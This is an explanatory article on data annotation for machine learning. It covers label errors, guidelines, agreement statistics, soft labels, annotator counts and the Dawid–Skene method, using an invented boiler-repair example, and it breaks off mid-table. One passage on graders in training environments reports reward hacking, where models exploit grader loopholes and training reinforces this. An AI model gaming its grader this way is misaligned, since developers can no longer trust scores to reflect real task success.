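# Data Labelling and Annotation: How Label Quality Affects AI Models, and What It Costs to Buy

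## What annotation is and how a label reaches a model

Data annotation means adding labels, descriptions, judgements and other information to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from the data and its developers can check the result. A label is the answer attached to one item, such as "cat" for a photograph, "spam" for an email, or "the second reply is better" for a pair of chatbot replies. The people who supply these answers are called annotators. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023) describes a range of annotators, from crowdworkers, who choose small tasks on an online platform for a payment fixed in advance, to doctors and other specialists, who are more expensive and harder to find.

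Wrong labels are common even in standard research datasets. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, gathered published estimates of error rates: 5.8% for ImageNet, a collection of photographs; 23.9% for TACRED, which records relations between the people and things named in a text; and as much as 30% for GoEmotions, which sorts online comments by emotion. Careless annotators account for only some of these errors. Many people handle a label before it reaches a model, and it can go wrong at any stage.

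### One message, from inbox to model

An invented boiler repair company has 10,000 customer messages and wants a model that marks each new message urgent or not urgent, so that staff can read the urgent ones first. One in ten of the 10,000 messages, or 1,000, is truly urgent, including this one: "Boiler showing E4 again. No rush, but my father is 86 and the house is getting cold."

The first decision is which messages to label. Klie and colleagues advise choosing texts that resemble the ones the model will receive in use. If the company exports its messages from June to August, hardly any will mention a cold house, and even careful labelling won't teach the model what such a message looks like.

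The next step is to write the annotation scheme, which lists the permitted labels, and the guidelines, which set out when to apply each one. Suppose the guidelines define "urgent" as "the customer asks for help the same day". The customer with the elderly father doesn't ask for same-day help, so annotators who follow the rule will all mark the message not urgent. The usual defence against flawed guidelines is a pilot, a small trial round. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for a project on Chinese court decisions, puts a pilot between the training of annotators and the real work. The pilot is meant to find labels that people dispute and rules that need rewriting, and the project does not count on using the pilot's labels.

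Klie and colleagues suggest filling the pilot with hard cases. They also warn that project managers who do the trial labelling themselves may rely on knowledge that later annotators lack. A boiler engineer may know that E4 means the boiler has shut itself down, but a crowdworker won't unless somebody writes it in the guidelines. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends one written document as the main training tool for a similar reason, so that people who join in the third month get the same instruction as those who joined in the first. These precautions seem to be less common than the advice implies. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found that few mentioned a pilot or annotator training.

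Then an annotator opens the message, reads "No rush", clicks "not urgent" and moves on. Tiredness and distraction cause slips like this. Annotators' habits also change with practice, so labels from the first week may not match those from the fifth. Beck also cites an earlier experiment in which non-native English speakers marked significantly fewer tweets as hateful than native speakers did. A second-language reader might well take a polite understatement like "No rush, but" literally.

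A reviewer may catch the slip. Some projects have experts inspect a sample of the labels, and others have a second group of annotators mark every label right or wrong. Sampling works less well when the important class is rare. Suppose the annotators miss one urgent message in five and make no other errors. A reviewer who checks 200 messages at random will see about 20 urgent ones and find about four mistakes. That 2% error rate looks acceptable, but it means that 200 urgent messages in the full 10,000 have the wrong label. Klie and colleagues recommend working in batches and checking each one, so that the team can retrain annotators or clarify a rule before the error spreads. If a rule changes, though, the earlier batches may no longer match the later ones.

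If several people labelled the message, the project still has to combine their answers. Most of the datasets in Klie and colleagues' survey that did this used a majority vote, and only three reported a statistical method. Suppose two annotators chose "not urgent" and one chose "urgent". The vote produces "not urgent", and the one correct answer disappears. A soft label, which records the share of annotators behind each answer, would have kept it. (Whether such a split is a mistake or a real difference of judgement is a separate matter.)

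Training treats whatever label this process produces as the target. Given the message, the model produces a probability that the message is urgent, say 0.2. The training program then computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label, which is 1 for urgent and 0 for not urgent. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled answer. With the correct label, "urgent", the loss is −log(0.2), or about 1.6. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. Repeated over many messages, these adjustments move the predictions towards the labels.

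With this loss, the push on the model's raw score for "urgent" is the label minus the prediction. The correct label gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, a strong push upwards, while the label from the majority vote gives 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, a weak push downwards. Nothing in the training procedure distinguishes the correct label from the wrong one. The wrong label also pushes harder as the model's prediction gets closer to the correct answer. If other messages have taught the model to give this one a probability of 0.9, the push becomes −0.9.

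Finally, the company tests the model on messages it kept out of training, using their labels as the answer key. A wrong label makes a correct prediction count as an error and gives credit to a model that has learned the annotators' mistake. A test can also mislead when every label is right. The customer wrote "again", so there is probably an earlier message about the same boiler. If the earlier message is in the training data and this one is in the test, a good score may partly reflect memory. OpenAI avoided this when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by dividing the data by user so that nobody's requests appeared in both the training and test data (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

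### What annotators produce

"Urgent" is a class label, which is chosen from a fixed list. The yearly ImageNet competition also used class labels, with one of 1,000 categories for each photograph.

Boxes and outlines add an object's location to its label. For part of the same competition, workers drew the smallest rectangle that contained all the visible parts of an object. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a process in which one worker drew a single box, a second checked that it was tight, and a third checked that every object in the picture had a box. Drawing a box takes much longer than answering a yes-or-no question, so checking one drawing cost less than collecting several and comparing them. In a test on ten categories, 99.2% of the boxes were accurate. Outlines follow the object's edge and take more work than boxes.

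A written demonstration is an example of the behaviour the developer wants. An annotator gets a request, such as the boiler message, and writes the reply a good assistant would give. Training then works much as before, except that each word of the reply acts as a label. The model predicts the next word, and the program compares the prediction with the word the annotator wrote. InstructGPT's first stage used about 13,000 requests with demonstrations. Voting is of little use here because two people will rarely write the same reply, and both replies may be good.

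In a preference comparison, an annotator only has to choose the better of two replies, which is easier than writing one. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine replies to the same request, which yields from 6 to 36 pairs. The pairs trained a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. Its loss for one pair is −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ is the score of the reply that the annotator preferred, *r*₂ is the score of the other, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred reply scores one point higher, the reward model in effect gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73. Training raises the preferred reply's score relative to the other's. The finished reward model then scores new replies from the chatbot, and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, makes high-scoring replies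 more likely. An annotator's mistake therefore reaches the chatbot indirectly, through a reward model that has generalised from it.

Some questions have an answer that a program can check, so a model can be trained on them with a verifiable reward. The annotator supplies a reference answer, such as the total a customer paid for three repairs, and the model receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 if not. For code, software tests take the place of the reference answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, uses demonstrations first, then preferences, then verifiable rewards.

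Most professional work has no single answer to match, and a rubric is an attempt to make it checkable anyway. It is a written list of criteria for one task. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight, have a language model judge whether a response meets it, and divide the weight of the criteria met by the total weight. A rubric for answering the boiler message might look like this, with the weights that they used for each grade of importance:

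| Criterion | Importance | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a visit the same day | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Asks whether the house has other heating | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Apologises for the repeated fault | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids advising the customer to open the boiler | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The reply scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with only one criterion, which a program can check.

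They also tried a looser version, in which the judging model reads the whole rubric and then gives one overall score. On HealthBench, a test made of clinical conversations, a model trained this way with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, against 23.9% for one trained on a judge's mark out of ten given without a rubric. HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, which probably inflates this result. On a multiple-choice science test, which gives the method no such advantage, rubrics written by a model gave a relative gain of up to 7%. The criteria therefore seem to add information that a mark alone lacks, though perhaps less than the HealthBench result suggests. Rubrics are also written in prose, so a vague criterion does the same damage as a vague guideline. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that a rubric's wording and format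 can change the scores.

### Labels and metadata

Training pushes the model towards the label. Metadata is information about the item or the label. For the boiler message, it might include the date, the language, the customer's number, who the annotator was, which version of the guidelines was in force and how many seconds the annotator took. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators record a dozen such facts about the replies they evaluated, including whether a reply contained made-up information or harmful advice, and used these facts to compare models.

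Whether a piece of information is metadata or a label depends on how it is used. "Language: Polish" is metadata for the boiler company but would be a label for anyone training a language detector. Confusing the two can spoil a model. Suppose the company's records contain a field called "escalated", which staff fill in after reading a message. A model that receives this field as an input will rely on it heavily and do very well in testing, but the field will be empty when a new message arrives.

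### From crowd work to paid professionals

Before ImageNet, a small group of annotators could label an image dataset by hand. PASCAL VOC, the leading competition of the time, had 19,737 images and 20 categories in 2010. The first ImageNet competition, held the same year, had about 1.46 million images and 1,000 categories. ImageNet's creators collected candidate pictures from search engines and had several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, vote on each one. They collected more votes for harder categories, since workers needed more votes to agree on a Burmese cat than on a cat. In 2012 a deep neural network beat its rivals in the competition by a wide margin, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats this as the moment the contest became famous in universities and industry.

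Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the competition's test images and found five errors, or about 0.3%, far below the 5.8% that Klie and colleagues quote. The way the question was put to workers probably explains part of the gap. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), workers saw one proposed label and said whether the object was in the picture, without seeing similar categories that might have fitted better. A worker could therefore answer honestly and still approve a poor label.

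Chatbots changed annotation work, which came to include writing example replies and ranking the model's replies. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this for InstructGPT. Annotators later preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion weights to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so a fairly small amount of human judgement improved usefulness more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

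The demand for expertise rose quickly after that. By 2024 developers were hiring lawyers, doctors and PhDs, and one company founder told Goldman (2024), in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*, that the data he needed had gone from middle-school to expert level within a couple of years. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on professionals who train AI to do their own jobs, models had become good at programming because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test existed for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies paid professionals to write tests. Katya, a former journalist interviewed for the feature, joined several hundred people who invented requests, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. One task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. She worked for Mercor, a vendor that pays 30,000 contractors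 more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

### What frontier developers buy in 2026

The developers of the most advanced models now buy much of their annotation as exercises for a model to attempt. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at such developers and their suppliers. An exercise usually consists of an environment and a task. The environment is a setting in which the model can act, such as a copy of a travel site or a spreadsheet program. The task is an instruction with a grader, which may be a software test or a model that applies a rubric. The model attempts the task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training reinforces what the model did in the better attempts. If all the attempts pass or all fail, the model learns nothing, so suppliers also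 have to set the right level of difficulty.

虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese and American data business, describes a task in which a manager writes only that he wants to see someone in Shanghai next week. The supplier builds a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system, and the model has to use them to work out who the person is and when both are free. Experts break the task into criteria, sometimes more than a hundred, because checking only that an email was sent could miss a wrong recipient or a missing attachment.

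Copying websites is slow, routine engineering, so developers have handed much of it to outside firms, according to SemiAnalysis, a research company that follows the AI industry. Vendors that once sold mainly human labels have moved into this work. Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds training environments for AI agents, in July (SiliconANGLE, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). Mercor's chief executive, Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that large ordinary companies are now buying what Mercor first made for the AI laboratories. The older kinds of work continue. Katya's second job, for example, was to rate chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.

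In these products, the grader does the job of the label. A wrong label on the boiler message gives the model one wrong example, but a grader with a loophole rewards every attempt that exploits it, and training then makes such attempts more common. This is known as reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as a key mark of quality, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

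## What counts as a correct label, and what agreement shows

When two annotators mark the boiler message not urgent and a third marks it urgent, the votes alone don't show who is right, or whether both answers are acceptable. At least four situations can produce that split.

When annotators disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button or not reading past "No rush", even though the rule and the message were both clear. The guideline may also be unclear. Under a rule to mark "serious heating problems" urgent, each annotator has to decide what counts as serious. In other cases the item itself may be ambiguous. "It's doing it again, please ring me" could refer to a smell of gas or to a noisy pipe, and rewriting the rule won't show which. Finally, annotators may understand both the rule and the message and still judge the case differently, because one thinks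 a cold house is an emergency for anyone aged 86 and another takes "no rush" at face value.

### Telling the causes apart

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people with experience of annotation projects, gives nearly the same list of causes. It adds a fifth, the wrong kind of annotator, such as a model answering a question meant to collect human preferences. Each cause needs a different remedy. Feedback or retraining helps with slips. An unclear guideline needs rewriting, and an ambiguous item needs either more information, such as the customer's previous message, or removal. For differences of judgement, the paper suggests tighter instructions, though that makes sense only where the project has good reason to impose one view. The paper also cites research on managers who treated all low-agreement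 work as careless and refused to pay for it. If an unclear guideline caused the disagreement, refusing to pay punishes the annotators without fixing the guideline.

Giving annotators some of the same items again weeks later helps to separate slips, which usually won't repeat, from settled judgements, which will. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported such a check. A "can't tell from this message" button helps to show whether the item lacks information or the rule has a gap.

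In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators judge their own reasons for choosing a label. The task, natural language inference, was to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a short explanation for every label. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names and marked each one valid or invalid. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation. In one pair, the first sentence said a newspaper insert could cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said inserts can cost as much as $5. An annotator who had chosen "contradicts" later withdrew that label, presumably after realising that a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum.

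By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping only the labels that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Pairs still had an average of 1.28 labels, so the original disagreement included both mistakes and real variation. These proportions won't hold everywhere, because the researchers chose pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed on, and some people may have changed their minds after reading a colleague's explanation.

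Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these labels with a statistical model that separates the difficulty of items, lasting differences between annotators, and passing lapses. When they took the consensus label as the truth, errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they took each annotator's own later verdict as the truth, errors varied far more between annotators than between items (1.19 and 0.05). Four annotators are too few for a precise estimate, but the results show that whether errors seem to come mainly from the items or the annotators depends on how error is defined.

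In their notation, the answer that annotator *i* sincerely considers correct for item *j* is *μ*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ, where *μ*ⱼ is the reading that people share and *δ*ᵢⱼ is that annotator's lasting difference from it. Assuming that every item has one correct label means setting every *δ* to zero. How safe this assumption is depends on the task.

### Three hard cases

If a photograph of a desk clearly shows a computer mouse and a keyboard, one annotator may label it "computer mouse" and another "keyboard". Both labels are correct, but the scheme allows only one, so this disagreement is a case of unclear guidelines. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet photographs that researchers use to score models, and found that a third needed more than one label. Another 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The original label usually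 came from the search term that had retrieved the picture, which might not describe its most prominent object.

Allowing several labels meant the team had to decide which objects to count. They first asked annotators to label every object, but the answer depended on how hard each annotator looked for tiny ones, so they changed the rule to objects that stand out at first sight. They also had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, compared with the estimates of 0.3% and 5.8% mentioned earlier. Part of the difference probably comes from what each check accepted as correct, since Volkov and colleagues also revised the category definitions.

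Suppose two specialists read the same lung scan, and one sees a tumour while the other sees an old scar. One of them may have missed a detail or have little experience with that kind of scan. If both are competent and careful, the scan may not contain enough information to decide. There is still one right answer, because the patient either has a tumour or doesn't, and a biopsy or a later scan might reveal it. An even split between specialists therefore reflects uncertainty about that fact. If the label is "needs a biopsy", disagreement can also come from how specialists weigh the risks. Two specialists could agree that the chance of cancer is 10% and still choose different labels, because one worries more about a missed tumour and the other about an unnecessary procedure.

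A remark that only some readers find offensive may have no single correct label. Chew and colleagues give the example "You're being ridiculous", which one person might call offensive every time and another never. But even with remarks like this, annotators often disagree less than their labels suggest. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three annotators describe what each of almost 3,000 Reddit comments implied about people. Agreement on whether a comment was potentially toxic ranged from 0.32 to 0.60 across six languages, on a scale where 0 is chance. The English annotators then reviewed 47 comments and sorted their disagreements by cause.

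All three annotators originally gave the same answer about these comments between 34% and 82% of the time, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and set aside answers that were different but compatible, the figure was at least 72% on every question. For example, one comment about an earthquake in Turkey contained both a claim that Turkish Muslims had been harmed and criticism of President Erdoğan. One annotator had recorded the claim and another the criticism. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings that the annotators considered defensible. These results are probably a little generous, because the annotators were judging their own disagreements, and only on comments whose toxicity they already agreed about.

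### How annotators' backgrounds affect the label

If a label depends partly on judgement, it also depends on who the project hires. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of the group a remark targets with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated remarks about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated remarks about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. A project that hired only outsiders therefore couldn't correct its labels by raising all the ratings or lowering them all.

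The evidence on how particular annotator traits affect labels is mixed. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, cites studies that found clear gender differences in toxicity labels and others on similar tasks that found little or none. In one of the studies, conservative annotators were more likely to label African American English as toxic and less likely to label racist language as toxic.

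Annotators' traits may matter only for certain texts, which would help to explain the conflicting results. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language with more than 205,000 labels in total. In the two they compared in full, no trait had a reliable effect by itself once they allowed for differences between individuals, but some combinations of trait and text did. In one dataset, the number of hateful words in a comment affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. The patterns varied between datasets, so it would be unwise to use a correction for age or gender that was based on another project's data.

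Some apparent differences of viewpoint between annotators come from the form they fill in. In Beck's experiments, putting two questions on separate screens changed the labels. Annotators also became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which annotators give the same label. Suppose two annotators each label the same 1,000 messages from the boiler company:

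| | Second annotator: urgent | Second annotator: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: urgent | 60 | 40 |
| First annotator: not urgent | 40 | 860 |

They agree on 920 messages, or 92%. But most messages are plainly not urgent, so two people could agree often without reading anything. Each annotator marked 10% of the messages urgent. If they had handed out labels at random at that rate, both would have chosen "urgent" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of messages and "not urgent" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

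κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that chance agreement is calculated from each annotator's own label rates. An annotator who marks everything "not urgent" would therefore get a kappa of 0, because they would match a careful colleague on 90% of these messages but chance agreement would also be 90%.

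Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If half the messages were urgent and the two annotators still differed on 80 of them, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84. This makes kappa values hard to compare between datasets with different label proportions. Here, though, the lower value is a useful warning, because the company cares most about the rare label, and the annotators agreed on only 60 of the 140 messages that at least one of them called urgent.

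Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if everyone's labels were pooled and paired at random. In the example *D*ₒ is 0.08 and *D*ₑ is about 0.18, so alpha is also about 0.56. The two measures match closely because both annotators used "urgent" at the same rate. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with partial disagreement. On a scale of "today", "this week" and "no hurry", for instance, a mismatch between "today" and "this week" can count for less than one between "today" and "no hurry". Most agreement measures assume one label per item, so they would count two different correct answers for the photograph of the desk as a disagreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used a version of alpha that gives partial credit when two sets of labels overlap.

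Researchers haven't settled on the best way to measure agreement between annotators, or on what score is high enough. Harvey and colleagues cite a review that identified 22 published measures, many of them mathematically equivalent. Several of their interviewees said that high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, but they pursued it anyway because outsiders expect it.

### Why agreement and correctness come apart

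Agreement between annotators is evidence that labels are reliable, meaning that repeating the labelling would give the same answers, but it doesn't show that they are valid, meaning that the answers are right. Suppose annotators use the earlier guideline, which defines "urgent" as asking for help the same day. Of 1,000 messages, 100 are truly urgent, but 30 of those describe a danger without asking for same-day help. Two careful annotators who follow the rule will mark all 30 as not urgent. Their agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, yet the labels miss 30% of the urgent messages. Adding a third annotator with the same guideline would make the labels look more secure without correcting the error.

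Annotators can also agree on a wrong label because they share the same ignorance. One ImageNet photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", but Volkov and colleagues traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and identified the snake as a sidewinder. The two species look almost identical to non-experts, so a larger crowd of non-experts might well have agreed on the wrong one. Annotators can also choose the same label while reading the text differently. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports this in about 13% of a language-inference dataset, based on the reasons annotators wrote for their labels.

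Trying to raise agreement can make labels less useful. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had helped label trial transcripts for passages that stereotyped women. The team couldn't easily decide whether an interrupted exchange counted once or three times, so it labelled longer passages to raise agreement. The labels then no longer showed how many times a speaker had repeated a sexual reference, although repetition affects how listeners respond.

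Good annotators may agree poorly because the items are hard. If the boiler company sends only its borderline messages for a second opinion, even experienced engineers will often disagree. The starting alpha of 0.35 in *VariErr NLI* is low partly because its items were selected in a similar way. Low agreement is a reason to read the disputed items and ask for explanations before blaming anyone.

### One reference label or a soft label

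A single reference label is useful when someone has to act on it, such as a member of staff who must either open a message now or leave it for later. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees needed one label per item for the work that followed, even though they believed the items were truly ambiguous. A single label also makes test scores easier to compare, and it suits questions of fact, such as whether a patient has a tumour. Some dissenting labels are simply errors, and a soft label keeps them.

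A defender of soft labels can reply that the decision should come after the model's prediction. Suppose that missing an urgent message costs the company ten times as much as opening a non-urgent one early. Staff should then open a message early if its chance of being urgent is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A majority vote labels a message 0 whether no annotators or a third of them called it urgent, so the label doesn't help the model distinguish the two cases. In the earlier example, the model gave the boiler message a probability of 0.2, and the majority label pushed its score down with a strength of 0.2. A soft label of one third would push the score up with a strength of 0.33 − 0.2 = 0.13.

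The positive case for soft labels is that disagreement carries information. Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the term in its title for differences that come from real disagreement, subjectivity or several plausible answers, and argued against throwing them away. Collecting more labels doesn't make such differences disappear, according to earlier research summarised in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026). Nor do they come mainly from people who can't decide. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that annotators who were free to choose several labels chose only one in 83% of their responses. Much of the variation lay between individuals who each gave a clear answer. (Preference comparisons show a similar pattern: *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an estimate that pure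 error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two datasets.)

The main difficulty is that the share of annotators who choose a label isn't the probability that the label is right. If three in ten people mark a message urgent, they may have noticed something the others missed, applied a stricter standard, or made a mistake. A different ten might give a different share. It is best to let annotators withdraw labels they gave by mistake, and then to treat the soft label as a description of how a particular group judged the item. This works well for an offensive remark but less well for the scan, where one biopsy result is better evidence than any number of opinions. Urgency is partly a question of fact (is gas escaping?) and partly one of judgement (how cold is too cold for an 86-year-old?), so the boiler company has reason to settle the factual cases and keep the individual votes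 on the others.

### How many annotators a soft label needs

Soft labels cost more because each item needs several annotators. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, May 2026) tested how many are enough. It used ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled for language inference by 100 annotators. Kohli trained a small language model on 2,179 of the pairs and tested it on 467 others. The training labels for each pair came from 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 randomly chosen annotators, or from all 100. For comparison, another version of the model learned only from majority labels.

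Kohli compared the results on two main measures, KL divergence and entropy correlation. KL divergence measures how far the model's predicted shares are from the human ones. It is the sum over all labels of *h* log(*h*/*p*), where *h* is the human share and *p* is the model's predicted share, so a perfect match gives 0. Entropy is 0 when one label has the whole share and highest when all labels have equal shares. The correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy shows whether the model's uncertainty is higher on items where annotators disagree more.

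| Annotators per item | KL divergence (lower is better) | Share of full gain | Entropy correlation (higher is better) | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

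About ten annotators were enough for the first measure, while the second needed 20 to 50. Soft labels made little difference to the third measure, accuracy. In the main comparison, the model's top answer matched the most common human answer 77.8% of the time with soft labels from all 100 annotators and 76.9% with majority labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

The number of annotators needed differs because the measures depend on different information. KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few annotators can estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares. If people split 62%, 25% and 13% on a pair of sentences, three random annotators will be unanimous about 26% of the time, making a contested item look clear. Three annotators will also disagree 27% of the time on an easier item with a 90–10 split, which will then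 look contested. In the first example, ten annotators will still miss the 13% answer about a quarter of the time, and twenty will miss it 6% of the time. A model trained on labels from few annotators can therefore learn roughly the right shares on average but still be poor at identifying which items divide people.

Kohli also tried label smoothing, a free substitute for soft labels that takes some probability from each majority label and spreads it evenly over all the possible answers. All five smoothing strengths improved the KL divergence, but none raised the entropy correlation above 0.49, compared with 0.64 for soft labels. Smoothing adds the same uncertainty to every item, so the model can't learn from it which items are uncertain. The heaviest smoothing beat soft labels on the most contested items, but its error on the clearest items was more than twice as high as theirs.

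The same pattern appeared in a smaller test on 990 chatbot conversations that annotators had rated safe or unsafe. Three annotators captured 90% of the gain in KL divergence and 62% of the gain in entropy correlation. The exact thresholds vary with the task, but the order seems to hold. For the boiler company, soft labels are therefore hard to justify if it only wants each message marked urgent or not urgent. If it wants the model to pass doubtful messages to a person, the entropy result applies, and three votes per message may be too few.

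ChaosNLI deliberately includes items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so a project with mostly clear messages would gain less from extra votes. Kohli also used the labels of all 100 annotators to decide when to stop training, which a project that can pay for only ten couldn't do. The set of items stayed the same, so the results don't show whether it is better to collect ten labels on each of 1,000 messages or one label on each of 10,000.

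## How annotator quality is estimated and controlled

When several annotators label the same message, the simplest way for the company to settle on one answer is to take the most common label. Majority voting works because people who err independently seldom make the same mistake on the same message. Suppose each annotator labels 80% of messages correctly. With three annotators, the majority is correct 89.6% of the time, which is the sum of the chances that all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) and that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). With five, it is correct 94.2% of the time. On 10,000 messages, going from one annotator to three and then five reduces the errors from 2,000 to 1,040 and then about 580, but raises the number of labels from 10,000 to 30,000 and then 50,000.

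This gain depends on the errors being independent. If everyone follows a wrong rule that covers 2,000 of the messages, each annotator is still right 80% of the time, but extra votes don't correct any of the errors. In practice, a mix of shared and independent errors is more likely. In the middle column below, the wrong rule covers 1,000 messages and each annotator also makes about 1,000 independent errors.

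| Annotators per message | All errors independent | Half shared, half independent | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% | 80.0% |

With half the errors shared, accuracy can never pass 90%, and five annotators come close to that limit.

Annotators' errors are closer to independent in some real datasets than in others. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) used six datasets that have both crowd labels and trusted answers. In one, a set of small photographs with three labels each, the average annotator was right 82.1% of the time and the majority 91.2%, almost exactly what the formula predicts. In another, ten people judged, for each pair of sentences, whether one follows from the other. The average annotator was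 right 83.6% of the time. If errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 99% of the time, but it was right only about 90% of the time. Part of the gap may come from a few weak annotators who supplied many of the labels, but some sentence pairs probably misled many people.

Voting can also make a rare class harder to find. If 10% of messages are urgent, annotators who recognise 40% of the urgent messages and 95% of the others are right 89.5% of the time overall. But a majority vote of three such annotators will recognise only 35% of the urgent messages, because each annotator is more likely to get those messages wrong than right.

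### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives a careful annotator and a careless one equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. They were working on patient records, where the true answer to a question is often unavailable.

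The method describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label when the correct label is "urgent" and when it is "not urgent". Measuring the annotators requires correct labels, and finding correct labels requires knowing how good the annotators are. The method therefore alternates between the two:

1. Guess the labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each annotator gave each label. This produces the confusion matrices and an estimate of how common urgent messages are.
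3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability that each message is urgent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each label the same 2,000 messages, of which 200 are truly urgent. Ana, who is careful, recognises 180 of the urgent messages and wrongly marks 18 routine ones as urgent. Ben and Carl skim, and each misses half the urgent messages but never marks a routine one as urgent. The method is given only their votes, not the true labels or the annotators' error rates.

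| Who voted "urgent" | Messages | Truly urgent | Majority label | Probability of urgent, first pass | Probability of urgent, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 45 | 45 | Urgent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ana and one other | 90 | 90 | Urgent | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Ben and Carl | 5 | 5 | Urgent | 0.99 | 1.00 |
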